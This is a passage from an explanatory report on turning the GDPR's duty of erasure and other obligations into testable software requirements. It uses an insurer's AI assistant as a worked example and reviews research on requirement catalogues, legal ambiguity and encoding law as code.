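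| 4 | Art. 12(3) | It needs more than one month | Announce the extension and the reasons within the first month |
| 5 | Art. 12(4) | It does not act on the request | Explain why within one month, and how to complain or go to court |
| 6 | Art. 19 | It has erased data that it had disclosed | Tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| 7 | Art. 19 | The person asks about the recipients | Say who they are |

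The one-month limit belongs to the third obligation, reporting to the customer. Erasure itself must happen without undue delay, which has no fixed time limit. A requirement to "erase within one month" merges the two obligations and would let a company wait four weeks to delete data it could delete today.

The obligation to erase data does not always depend on a request. Article 17(1) of the GDPR gives the person a right to erasure and separately obliges the controller to erase data when one of the listed grounds applies. In March 2024, in a case about a Budapest district council, the EU's Court of Justice treated these as two independent situations. A system that deletes data only when a customer asks therefore meets only part of the obligation.

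The six grounds are alternatives, but two of them have further conditions inside them, and several refer to other provisions.

| Ground in Article 17(1) | Provisions it refers to |
|---|---|
| (a) The data are no longer necessary for the purposes for which the controller collected or used them | None |
| (b) The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis exists | Articles 6(1)(a) and 9(2)(a) |
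| (c) The person objects and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, or the person objects to direct marketing | Articles 21(1) and 21(2) |
| (d) The processing was unlawful | None, but the answer depends on the rest of the GDPR |
| (e) EU or member state law requires erasure | The law in question |
| (f) The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child | Article 8(1) |

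Article 17(3) lists the five exceptions. They cover processing that is necessary for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or member state law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably prevent or seriously impair that work
- legal claims

The exceptions apply to the first two obligations only. A controller that lawfully keeps everything must still answer the request and give its reasons.

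They also apply only "to the extent that" the processing is necessary. A company may need a document for one purpose and have no remaining justification for using it for another. One way to encode this is to test each item of data *d* separately for each use *u*. Let *G(d, u)* be true if at least one of the six grounds applies, and *E(d, u)* be true if at least one of the five exceptions does. The rule for the first obligation is then:

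Erase(d, u) = G(d, u) and not E(d, u)

If the result is true, the controller must stop keeping that item for that use. It must delete the item completely once no lawful use remains. In defeasible logic, the same rule has two parts and a priority:

- R1: if G(d, u), then the controller must erase d for use u.
- R2: if E(d, u), then the controller need not erase d for use u.
- R2 overrides R1.

When facts are missing, the single formula gives no answer until someone has settled every possible exception. Under the defeasible version, the controller must erase the data unless someone establishes an exception. This matches the article, which makes erasure the default, but using the rule to trigger deletion automatically is risky because nobody can undo a deletion. A sensible system would use R1 to open a case and require a person to check for exceptions before deleting anything.

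### Applying the rule to the insurer's customer

Suppose the insurer has paid the customer's claim for the burst pipe and is suing the plumber who caused the leak when the erasure request arrives. National tax law requires the insurer to keep payment records for several years. The insurer has finished fine-tuning the assistant and does not plan to reuse the training conversations.

| Data and use | Ground | Exception | Result |
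|---|---|---|---|
| Four conversations, kept for training | (a) | None | Erase |
| Claims notes, kept so that the assistant can answer the customer's questions | (a) | None | Erase from the retrieval store |
| Claims notes, kept for the lawsuit | (a), since the claim is closed | Legal claims | Keep in the legal file until the insurer no longer needs them for the claim |
| Payment record, kept for tax | (a), since the insurer has paid | Legal obligation | Keep for the period the law sets |
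| Stored inference "likely to cancel" | (a) | None | Erase |

The two rows on claims notes show why the rule needs the variable *u*. The insurer can keep the notes for the lawsuit, but the lawsuit doesn't justify leaving a copy where the assistant can search it. A rule that checked only the document would either destroy evidence or leave the notes in the retrieval store for years.

A lawyer might argue that ground (a) does not apply to the payment record, because the insurer still needs it for tax. The insurer would keep the record whether it relied on this argument or on an exception, but the catalogue should state which one it relies on, because the two can lead to different results if another ground applies. For example, if the insurer had obtained the data unlawfully, ground (d) would apply and only an exception could justify keeping the record.

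These results determine the other obligations. The second does not apply because the insurer never published the data. Unless it announces an extension, the insurer must tell the customer by 3 April what it has erased and why it is keeping the rest. It must also notify the recipients of the erased data. The cloud company is one of them, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient covers processors. The model's weights are a separate question.

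### How a missed cross-reference changes the rule

Following cross-references takes legal judgement. In *A legal cross-references taxonomy for reasoning about compliance requirements*, Maxwell, Antón and colleagues classified references in HIPAA and American financial privacy law by their effect, such as adding detail to a requirement or introducing a conflicting requirement or definition. They found five sets of conflicting requirements this way.

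Maxwell and colleagues then tested whether software practitioners could apply the classification, and concluded that they were not well equipped to understand how cross-references affect their software. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) state the finding more strongly, writing that professional engineers are unable to classify legal cross-references accurately. Someone with legal training should review the classifications, because a trace link to the right article is of little use if the engineer mistakes an exception for extra detail.

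References can also form chains. *A Framework for Extracting and Modeling HIPAA Privacy Rules for Healthcare Applications* (Alshugran and Dichter, 2016) describes a HIPAA paragraph on suspending a patient's right to a list of disclosures. That paragraph refers to the one before it, which refers to a different section, so an analyst has to read all three to model the rule. Article 17 has a similar chain. Ground (c) cites the right to object in Article 21(1), which covers only processing based on a public task or on legitimate interests under Article 6. If the insurer processed some data solely because its contract with the customer required it, an objection under Article 21(1) would not create a duty to erase that data, but an engineer who read only Article 17 would accept the objection.

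The exceptions in Article 17(3) are easier to overlook because paragraph 1 does not mention them. Instead, paragraph 3 opens by stating that paragraphs 1 and 2 do not apply in the cases it lists. An analyst who starts from a rule and follows only the references in its own text will miss such exceptions. Breaux and Antón call them inverse exceptions, and 10 of their 168 HIPAA dependencies were of this kind.

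Software can miss these links too. The tool that Nair and Anish built with a language model correctly found 196 cross-references in the GDPR and missed 36. It missed "paragraphs 1 and 2" in Article 14(3) because the phrase names no article. Article 17(3) refers to earlier paragraphs of Article 17 in the same way. A requirement also has to state what its references point to. From Article 28(3), the tool produced a requirement that the system respect "the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which a programmer cannot implement without going back to the law.

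Suppose the insurer's analyst, or a tool, misses the reference in Article 17(3). The exceptions are then attached to no obligation, and the rule shrinks to:

Erase(d, u) = G(d, u)

Both versions produce the same result for the training conversations and the stored inference, so tests on those records would not reveal the mistake. But the shortened rule also requires deleting the payment record and the legal file. The insurer would break tax law and destroy evidence in its case against the plumber, even though its system passed every test written from the incomplete entry. To catch the error before data is deleted, the team should follow the references inside Article 17 and also search the whole law for provisions that refer to it.

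## Writing testable requirements and organising the catalogue

The seven obligations from Article 17 are precise enough for a lawyer but not yet for a programmer to implement. "Erase the data without undue delay" doesn't specify which databases to search, what starts the deletion or how many days it may take. A requirement has to specify these details, and the catalogue has to record them with their legal source so that someone can check or change them later.

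### From an obligation to a requirement

A testable requirement specifies what the system must do, the event that triggers it, and a limit, such as a deadline. The acceptance test creates the event and checks that the system performs the required action within the limit.

Kneuper's *Translating Data Protection into Software Requirements* uses a standard template for many requirements, in which the system provides somebody with the ability to do something. Kneuper writes "shall" when a requirement is necessary for GDPR compliance and "should" when a company has other ways to comply. For example, the system shall let the controller identify data that the company no longer needs. It should also let the controller anonymise those data, and should let the controller delete them, including copies in backups.

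These requirements state only what the system must be able to do. A system could meet the deletion requirement by having a delete function that nobody uses. Adding a trigger and a time limit fixes this, as in "when a retention period ends, the system shall delete the record within three days". The controller must either anonymise or delete the data, but Kneuper words both options as "should" requirements and explains the obligation in the surrounding text. A team that copied only the requirements into its task list might therefore treat both as optional.

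Software cannot make every decision that an obligation calls for. Kneuper points out that the organisation, not the software, usually has to check the conditions on people's rights. Hjerppe, Ruohonen and Leppänen (2019), in *The General Data Protection Regulation*, describe a design for a Finnish software company that combines human and automated steps. A logged-in user submits an erasure request, and an administrator approves or declines it. After approval, a central module broadcasts the request to every service registered to receive such messages, and each service deletes its copy of the user's data.

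The insurer could use the same design, with a privacy lawyer in place of the administrator. The weak point is registration, because if the team that runs the retrieval store forgets to register it, the store never receives the message and keeps the customer's claims notes. Someone therefore has to maintain an inventory of every system that holds personal data and compare it with the list of registered services.

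When a person and a program share an obligation, each needs a time limit. If only the program has one, and it starts when a lawyer approves a deletion request, the request could wait months for approval while every deletion test passes.

### The catalogue record

Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale's *The Grace Period Has Ended* provides a template for recording requirements. In one example, staff at a university can open the full academic record of any current or former student, and the requirement is that IT staff shall implement access controls. The completed template gives the requirement an identifier, author, revision number and date, and links it to the GDPR articles and the situation at the university, so it can be traced back to the law. But the template has no field for exceptions, acceptance tests or evidence, and two software analysts who reviewed the requirements noted that they did not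 explain how to implement the controls.

The table adds those fields and fills them in for the insurer's duty to erase data under Article 17(1), first badly and then well. The insurer chose the deadlines in the better record, since the GDPR doesn't set a number of days for erasure.

| Field | Weak record | Better record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 17 | ERA-1.1 |
| Source and version | GDPR | GDPR, Article 17(1) and (3), text adopted in 2016 |
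| Duty holder | The system | The insurer, as controller. The cloud company deletes on its instructions |
| Condition | The customer asks | At least one of the six grounds applies, with or without a request |
| Exception | None | The five in Article 17(3), checked for each item of data and each use |
| Chosen reading | Blank | "Without undue delay" means a decision within ten days and deletion within three more. The head of legal approved this on 15 January 2027 |
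| Human task | Blank | A privacy lawyer decides what to erase and records the ground and any exception |
| Requirement | The system shall delete the customer's data within one month | When the lawyer approves erasure of an item for a use, the system shall delete every copy held for that use within three days, and again if someone restores an older backup |
| Acceptance test | Delete a customer and check that the profile has gone | Create a customer with four conversations, a payment record, a stored inference and a claims note held in both the retrieval store and the legal file. Approve erasure of everything except the payment record and the legal file. After three days, only those two remain. Restore last week's backup and check again |
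| Evidence | "Done" | The dated test result and, for each real case, the lawyer's decision and a deletion log |
| Owner | IT | Head of privacy |
| Not covered | Blank | The model's weights (see ERA-1.2) |

The weak record's test checks only that something was deleted, so a system could pass by deleting the customer's profile and leaving all four conversations in the training set. A system could also pass after destroying the legal file, because the weak test, unlike the better one, does not check that data that must be kept is still there.

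Erasing data for one use but not another is probably the hardest part to build. Hjerppe and colleagues labelled every place in their code that handles personal data so that a program can list them all automatically, but they accept that the labels do not show why the code uses the data. The insurer would have to store the use with each copy so that the system could tell the legal file's copy of a claims note from the assistant's. The deletion log should contain a case number and not the deleted text, because otherwise the log would be another copy to erase.

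The last row is needed because the insurer is running an AI system. Without that row, a manager who saw the passed test might tell the customer that the assistant no longer holds any information about them. ERA-1.2 stays open, with its own owner, until the insurer decides what to do about the model's weights.

### What the published research catalogues contain

A team can start from catalogues that researchers have already published. Sangaroonsilp, Dam and colleagues built one of the broadest in *Mining and Classifying Privacy and Data Protection Requirements in Issue Reports* (2021). Three researchers independently read 149 statements from the GDPR and 63 from ISO/IEC 29100, an international privacy framework. They found 100, 95 and 97 requirements in the GDPR statements, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of them then added requirements from Thailand's data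 protection act and from the privacy framework of APEC, a group of Asia-Pacific economies. This gave 249 requirements, which the researchers merged into 71.

| Catalogue | Sources | Size | Grouping | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sangaroonsilp and colleagues | 19 GDPR articles, ISO/IEC 29100, Thai law, APEC framework | 71 requirements | Seven goals, such as notice, breach and security | Agreement between researchers, then a trial on 1,374 issue reports |
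| Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale | GDPR Articles 5 and 25, with controls from standards and research | 40 privacy controls | The seven principles in Article 5 | Five researchers judged the controls, and two analysts reviewed requirements for a university |
| Hjerppe and colleagues | GDPR articles that affect software architecture | 9 requirements | Five areas, such as users' rights and traceability | Use in one company's software |
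| Kneuper | GDPR | 26 requirements | Mainly the principles in Article 5 | Legal commentaries, expert review and comparison with other publications |

The size of a catalogue is a poor measure of how much law it covers. Some of the difference in size comes from scope. Abualhaija and colleagues wrote 108 requirements for the rights of access and portability alone. Kneuper lists the individual rights but, for lack of space, does not work through them, so none of Kneuper's 26 requirements calls for the system to give people a copy of their data. The entries also differ in kind. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale's 40 controls are techniques, such as encryption or logging, and one technique can serve many obligations.

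Merging requirements shortens the list but can remove duties. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues combined three statements about withdrawing consent. ISO/IEC 29100 calls for withdrawal to be easy and free of charge, the GDPR statement requires controllers to tell people that they can withdraw, and the Thai act gives people the right to withdraw. The merged requirement is only to allow people to withdraw consent, so a company could meet it while charging for withdrawal and not telling people that they can withdraw.

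Splitting rules into separate requirements increases the count. The same team derived six requirements from the GDPR's rules on erasure. One lets people erase their data, and the other five have the system erase data in particular circumstances. Two of those five, for data no longer necessary and for purposes that have expired, divide a single ground in Article 17(1). None of the six covers erasure that another law requires, or data that an online service collected from a child. The one on withdrawn consent doesn't mention that the company may have another legal basis for keeping the data. The insurer's single record, ERA-1.1, is more complete than these six requirements because it covers all six grounds and all five exceptions.

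Sangaroonsilp and colleagues list 71 requirements, but the totals for their seven categories add up to 91 because some requirements appear under several goals. The overlap is useful to readers, since a security engineer and a lawyer will look for the same requirement in different places. A catalogue can keep this benefit without double counting if it stores each requirement once and tags it with its article, component and owner.

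None of the checks in the table establishes that a catalogue is complete. Kneuper says there is no formal way to validate such a list, and looked for gaps by comparing it with five other publications. This comparison can't reveal a requirement that every author missed. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale accepted a control for a principle if most of their five researchers judged it suitable. They found at least one control for every principle, but a suitable control may satisfy only part of a principle. Hjerppe and colleagues showed that a company could build their requirements, but did not address actual legal compliance.

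In the most unusual of these checks, Sangaroonsilp and colleagues matched issue reports, in which developers record bugs and requested features, to their requirements. They used 1,374 privacy-related reports from the Chrome browser and the Moodle learning platform. Letting people erase their data was among the three most common requirements in both projects. Pairs of researchers often chose different requirements for the same report, with agreement of only 0.45 to 0.51 before they discussed their answers. The team blames vague reports, which is plausible, but the low agreement also suggests that developers would struggle to use the taxonomy consistently on their own. Because the trial covers only what developers on two projects worked on, it cannot show a legal duty that both the developers and the taxonomy missed.

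### Regulators' catalogues and guidance on AI

Regulators publish catalogues of their own. Germany's data protection authorities use the Standard Data Protection Model, a method for turning the GDPR's principles into technical and organisational measures. It sorts the legal requirements under seven goals: data minimisation, availability, confidentiality, integrity, transparency, unlinkability and intervenability. Unlinkability means using the data only for the stated purpose. Intervenability means the controller can step in at any time, for instance to correct or delete data.

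The authorities' joint conference, the DSK, applied this model to AI in June 2025. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025) combines the seven goals with four phases of an AI system's life: design, development, introduction and operation. This gives 28 combinations, and a team can look for gaps by checking whether its catalogue has an entry for each. For six of them, the DSK sees no requirements specific to AI, so the measures for ordinary software are enough.

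The DSK wrote this guidance mainly for developers and did not examine the extra questions that arise when a company adapts someone else's model, as the insurer does. The insurer would also need the DSK's guidance on using AI, which the DSK describes as a guide and not an exhaustive catalogue, and its later guidance on systems that retrieve documents.

Other regulators organise their material differently. Spain's authority published audit requirements for AI in 2021, which group possible checks under headings such as purpose, data management and validation. They suit a reviewer better than a programmer. The French authority, the CNIL, publishes numbered sheets on separate questions. The *ONKIDA synopsis*, from the authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI), is a table showing which GDPR provisions each regulator's AI guidance covers. For example, it points to the CNIL's sheet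 4 for legal bases and sheet 8 for legitimate interests.

The Data Protection Authority of Belgium's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and the GDPR* (2024) is the easiest for a software team to start using. It contains 12 user stories (short statements of what somebody needs and why), all about a car insurer that uses AI to set premiums.

The requirements derived from the erasure duty depend heavily on the choice of catalogue, as a comparison of the German and Belgian documents shows. The German guidance is useful in three of the four phases. The right-hand column shows requirements that the insurer could derive from it, though the 30-day period is again the insurer's own choice.

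| Phase | What the DSK recommends | Possible requirement for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Make people's data findable, and leave time before training for them to use their rights | The system shall find all of a customer's conversations by customer number, and shall block fine-tuning until 30 days after the insurer has informed customers |
| Development | Build the measures planned during design | Before each run, the system shall remove conversations that the lawyer has approved for erasure |
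| Introduction | Nothing specific to AI | None beyond ordinary software |
| Operation | Erase stored inputs and outputs, and deal with the model too if it contains the information. Use filters only as a stopgap | After an approved erasure, the system shall delete the customer's prompts and answers from the logs and open a case under ERA-1.2 |

The design requirement to keep a customer number on every conversation makes erasure possible, but it also keeps customers identifiable in the training set, which works against data minimisation. The DSK acknowledges that its goals can conflict and asks developers to balance them. The insurer could replace the numbers with codes and keep the key in a separate system, so that the people who train the model cannot look customers up.

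Starting in the design phase matters because the insurer can easily remove a conversation before training. Almada's *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection*, a training course commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, is also organised around the life of an AI system, but it puts its session on individual rights under deployment. A team that planned its work by those headings might not think about erasure until after the model has been trained.

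A team working only from the Belgian user stories would write none of the requirements in the table. The brochure mentions the right to erasure in its summary of the GDPR, but none of the 12 stories covers it. The stories are more helpful on accuracy, where the suggested measures include a portal where customers can check their data and alerts for missing or doubtful entries.

The brochure also needs checking against the law. In one story, the car insurer carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. A car insurer may still find the assessment worthwhile, but should record it in the catalogue as good practice unless another part of the Act applies.

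### Duties that software cannot perform

Catalogues written for programmers tend to omit duties that people, rather than software, must carry out. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues left out the GDPR's articles on data protection officers, who advise an organisation on data protection and monitor its compliance. They reasoned that these articles concern governance, that controllers make the main decisions about processing, and that no issue report mentioned such duties. The last reason is weak, because developers use issue reports to track software work. The reports did not mention data breaches either, yet the taxonomy has six requirements on breaches.

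One of the 71 requirements is for the system to give people the data protection officer's contact details, but because of this omission, none requires the company to appoint an officer. Kneuper omits the officer's role too, but keeps some organisational duties as constraints, such as documenting the purpose before collecting any data. Hjerppe and colleagues admit that their focus on architecture hides many of the GDPR's non-technical requirements.

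The loss could be serious for the insurer. It tracks its car insurance customers' driving through an app, so Article 37 would probably require it to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 requires it to involve the officer in good time and forbids giving the officer other tasks that create a conflict of interest. If the head of data science were also the officer, a request for erasure from the customer with the burst pipe would require them to advise on whether to retrain a model that their own department had spent months building. The insurer could then breach Article 38 even if its deletion software passed every test.

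A duty like this still fits the catalogue record if a human task replaces the software requirement and a periodic review replaces the acceptance test. For example, the company secretary could check each January that the officer has no role in deciding how the company uses personal data, and keep the appointment letter and organisation chart as evidence.

Excluding whole articles as "not software" also loses requirements that a programmer could build. Article 38(2), for example, obliges the company to give its data protection officer access to personal data and processing operations. At the insurer, that could mean a read-only account for the training set, the logs and the retrieval store, with a test that the officer can open the records of the latest fine-tuning run.

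## Handling ambiguous legal wording

The insurer's head of legal read "without undue delay" as ten days to decide on an erasure request and three more to delete the data. A regulator might have chosen other numbers. Much legal wording permits more than one reasonable reading, but a program can implement only one. Unless someone at the company chooses that reading deliberately, a programmer will choose it without meaning to.

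### Six types of ambiguity

In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey and colleagues define six types of ambiguity, drawing on software engineering, law and linguistics. They tested the types on American rules for health records, but all six also occur in the GDPR.

| Type | Meaning | Example from the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or phrase has several valid meanings | Article 15(3) gives people a right to a "copy" of their data, which could mean a copy of the original document or only of the data in it |
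| Syntactic | The grammar allows several readings | Article 22(1) covers "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, which produces legal effects". Either the decision or the profiling could produce them |
| Semantic | The words and grammar are clear, but the sentence still has several meanings in its context | Under Article 26, companies that "jointly determine" the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They might take one decision together, or separate decisions that fit together |
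| Vagueness | The wording allows borderline cases | Article 35 requires an impact assessment for processing health data on a "large scale", with no number of people |
| Incompleteness | The sentence has too little detail to act on | Under Article 7(1), a controller must be able to demonstrate that someone consented, but the article doesn't specify what record is enough |
| Referential | It is unclear what a word or phrase refers to | Article 13(2)(f) requires notice of automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases", of its logic. "Those cases" could be all automated decisions or only those that Article 22 covers |

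The type of ambiguity suggests where to look for an answer. A court may already have settled a lexical ambiguity, as the EU's Court of Justice has for "copy". To resolve a syntactic ambiguity, a lawyer can compare the GDPR's other language versions, which are equally authentic. In the German text of Article 22(1), for example, the word order ties the legal effects to the decision. But the GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "large scale", so closer reading won't provide one.

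Some ambiguities are drafting accidents, and others are deliberate. Legislators often leave a term open so that the law does not depend on a technical standard that will soon be out of date. Massey and colleagues give the example of a law that requires "reasonable" encryption without naming an algorithm. The GDPR similarly requires "appropriate" security measures, since a bakery's mailing list and a hospital's patient records need different protection. "Necessary" and "undue delay" are also open because what counts as either depends on the circumstances.

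Engineers can ask a lawyer what an accidentally ambiguous provision means, and the answer will usually hold for every company. If the wording is deliberately open, the company must decide what the provision requires in its own situation and revisit the decision when that situation changes. A government or industry standard can sometimes make an open term specific enough to build from. Massey and colleagues would send everything else to a legal expert.

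### How well people recognise ambiguity

To find out whether readers notice these problems, Massey and colleagues recruited students from a graduate class on privacy technology, policy and law. They used the answers of 17 students. Nine described themselves as technologists, and the other eight were more interested in law or business. After a tutorial on the six types of ambiguity, the students had 50 minutes to mark examples in 104 lines (23 paragraphs) of American rules for certifying electronic health-record systems. They also judged whether software engineers should be able to build software that complies with each paragraph.

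The students marked 33.47 ambiguities each on average, or about one for every three lines. Vagueness was the most common type, and the six types covered 97.5% of everything they marked. The students also found ambiguities the researchers had missed after many readings. One rule requires a system to end a session after "a predetermined time of inactivity", and a student pointed out that "time" could mean a time of day, in which case the system would log everyone out when the clinic closed.

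However, the students seldom agreed with one another. Their agreement on whether a paragraph was unambiguous was 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether engineers could implement it was 0.005, which is indistinguishable from chance. Their backgrounds may partly explain the differences. The students interested in law and business found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness. The technologists also marked an average of 3.2 gaps each as deliberate, compared with 0.1 for the other group. An engineer's opinion that a gap is deliberate is therefore weak evidence that the legislator intended it.

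Unintended ambiguity made the students less likely to judge a paragraph implementable. When they had marked an unintended ambiguity in a paragraph, they still thought engineers should be able to comply with it in 104 of 178 cases (58%), counting each student's verdict on each paragraph separately. When they had marked none, they thought so in 112 of 121 cases (93%).

The 58% suggests that many engineers would build from wording they know to be unclear. This is harmless when only one reading makes practical sense, but the researchers did not separate harmless ambiguities from dangerous ones. Their question may also have caused some of the disagreement, because "should be able to build" can express either a prediction or a wish.

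The results may not carry over, because the study used one small class of students and one section of American law. The rules in that section were certification criteria for software, so they were already closer to requirements than most of the GDPR is. The researchers also had no reference answers. They argue that ambiguity is subjective and that comparing the students with experts would be misleading, so their counts measure the ambiguities readers noticed, not the number in the text.

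In a larger follow-up (*A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements*, 2015), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues had 48 people mark 373 ambiguities. The participants were consistent in picking out which words and phrases were ambiguous but could not agree on why. The researchers conclude that engineers can flag the wording and someone with other expertise should resolve it. In a catalogue, the flag therefore matters more than the type of ambiguity an engineer assigns to it.

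### What happens when people encode the same law separately

Flagging works only for ambiguities that somebody notices. Having several people independently turn the same provision into code, then comparing the results, can reveal others. The people who first tried to write law as code assumed that a literal translation would be enough. Researchers now question that assumption, according to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024).

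In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia each encoded the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act without consulting one another. The sections allow fair use of a work for purposes such as research, criticism or news reporting. In the second week, the assistants met for two hours to agree on the key terms, then encoded three different sections. The researchers who ran the experiment then tidied the code from both weeks, for example by standardising names and verb tenses. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of coders.

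| Code compared | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| First week, as written | 4% | 0% |
| First week, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Second week, as written | 58% | 1% |
| Second week, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

Much of the initial difference was in naming, and a short meeting seems to have removed a good deal of it. Even with an agreed vocabulary and tidied code, fewer than four rules in ten matched. Some remaining differences were harmless, such as when one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two. Others changed the law's meaning. The Act lists matters that a court "shall" consider when deciding whether a use is fair, but one of the three coders recorded them as facts instead of obligations. One coder also treated "research or study" as a single idea, although an Australian court had considered the two words separately. The percentages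 are only a rough guide because there were three coders and the sections changed each week.

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test with 15 teams. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each team had up to five hours to build an online tool from an extract of American bankruptcy law. The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts for fraud, family support payments and student loans. Bankruptcy can cancel student loans, however, if repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

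Part of the task was unambiguous. Courts consider each type of debt separately, so a tool should give separate advice on each, but only two of the 15 tools did, one from each kind of team. Some teams thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan, and others built tools that stopped asking questions once the user reported owing child support.

"Undue hardship" is deliberately open-ended, and American courts use two competing tests for it. None of the nine teams without a law student recognised it as ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left the user to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. All six teams with a law student saw the problem, but five made the courts' tests stricter to make them easier to program. Several replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although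 courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. The sixth team designed its tool to refer users to a lawyer.

Adding a lawyer to the team therefore helps people notice ambiguity but does not ensure they resolve it well. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not take part in testing. In the one mixed team that structured its tool correctly, members spent time explaining the law and the code to each other. The participants were students working for an afternoon, much as at a hackathon, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded companies with long schedules. The tendency to choose a stricter rule is still relevant to privacy, because a team that replaces "without undue delay" with "one month" also gets a simple number but disadvantages the person the law protects.

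Software can automate the comparison of different readings of a requirement. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines into logic several times. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then searched for a situation in which two translations gave different answers, and found one for 12 of the requirements. In their example, a requirement sets a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the translations differ on whether exactly 33°C is allowed.

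The model then reworded the 12 requirements until its translations agreed. A company can reword its own requirements but not a statute, where it can only record which reading it has chosen. Agreement among translations doesn't prove that a reading is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Recording an interpretation

*Modeling, Analyzing and Communicating Regulatory Ambiguity* (Kempe, Semsar and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for documenting ambiguities by applying it to Article 17. For each ambiguity, 11 graduate students with experience as software developers recorded the exact words, the type of ambiguity, their reasoning, its effect on the design (rated from 1 to 5), whether it looked intentional, and whether an engineer could write a requirement without further advice. They worked alone first and then in three groups, each of which tried to merge its members'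 records into one.

All 11 participants completed an individual record, and two of the three groups produced a joint one. The third group ran out of time, partly because of trouble with its video calls. Seven participants described parts of Article 17 as confusing, unclear or complex, and one could not tell at first whether the text meant the data subject or the controller. The trial shows that developers can produce a list of questions for a lawyer, but Kempe and colleagues did not have an outside expert check whether the lists were accurate or complete.

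A company needs to go further and settle the questions. The following procedure combines the documentation that Kempe and colleagues used with the steps needed to reach and maintain a decision:

1. Flag the term. An engineer copies the exact words and notes how much the answer would change the design.
2. List the reasonable readings and the authority behind each, from a binding judgment down to the team's own opinion.
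3. Choose one. Someone with responsibility for legal decisions does this, after an engineer has explained what each reading would mean for the system.
4. Record who chose it, when and why, including the reasons for rejecting the others.
5. Attach a test that a system built on a rejected reading would fail.
6. Set a date for review and list the events that would bring it forward.

The flagged term in the insurer's case is "without undue delay" in Article 17(1). The GDPR's text supports three readings of this term, some more strongly than others. The insurer's lawyers would also search for court judgments and regulators' guidelines, which could outweigh arguments based on the text.

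| Reading | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | It protects the customer best | "Undue" implies that some delay is acceptable, and someone must check the exceptions before deleting anything |
| Within one month | Article 12(3) gives the controller up to a month to report to the customer | Article 12(3) requires the report "without undue delay and in any event within one month". If the two phrases meant the same, one would be redundant |
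| No longer than the case requires | It fits the word "undue". Recital 87 judges delay in reporting a data breach partly by the breach's gravity and consequences | It gives no number, and the recital is not binding and concerns a different duty |

The head of legal chooses the last reading, which requires a specific number of days. Suppose the privacy team times its work and finds that it needs up to one day to confirm a customer's identity, two to locate all the copies and seven for a lawyer to check the grounds and exceptions, for a total of ten days. The deletion software needs up to three more to reach every system. The record should state that these are calendar days, because for a request that arrives on Wednesday 3 March 2027, ten calendar days end on 13 March and ten working days end on 17 March.

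The latest date for deletion is therefore 16 March. But if the lawyer approves the erasure on 5 March, the three days start then and the data must be gone by 8 March. A good acceptance test uses this early approval because it would catch a system that always waited until the thirteenth day, which a test with approval on 13 March would miss.

Even a good test checks only the insurer's reading of the law. If a simple request sits unopened for nine days and the lawyer then approves it in five minutes, the system passes the ten-day test, but the insurer would struggle to explain why the delay was not undue. Ten days should be an upper limit, and someone should regularly check how long cases wait with nobody working on them.

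Thirteen days may also be too long if the insurer fine-tunes its assistant again. If a run started on 8 March, the lawyer's approval of an erasure on 10 March could come too late to keep the conversations out of the new weights. The record should therefore also require the system to keep a customer's conversations out of any new training run from the day the request arrives until the lawyer decides.

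The head of legal approved the interpretation on 15 January 2027, so the insurer could review it a year later. The insurer should review it sooner if there is a relevant judgment or guideline, or if its own technology changes. For example, if new software could delete every copy within an hour, three days would become hard to defend even though the law had not changed.

Such a record is also useful to outsiders. A 2024 dissertation, *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry*, examined the process that Kempe and colleagues tested, and presented it to a focus group to get an auditor's view. It concludes that these records help show that a company knew about the grey areas in its obligations and discussed them. This is evidence of care, but a regulator can still reject the company's interpretation.

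### Can privacy law be hard-coded?

Some scholars doubt that this kind of work can achieve much. In *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, Koops and Leenes (2013) consider what the EU's then-proposed duty of "privacy by design", now in Article 25 of the GDPR, would mean for online businesses. On an extreme interpretation, companies would have to embed data protection rules in their software so that the system itself ensured compliance. Koops and Leenes identify five complications and conclude that nobody should interpret the duty that way. They suggest that fostering the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems may be more productive.

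Leenes had practical experience of the problem from working on the legal requirements for ENDORSE, an EU-funded project to develop compliance software. *Early Lessons Learned in the ENDORSE Project* (Olislaegers, 2012) explains that such software is attractive because compliance is difficult or burdensome, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

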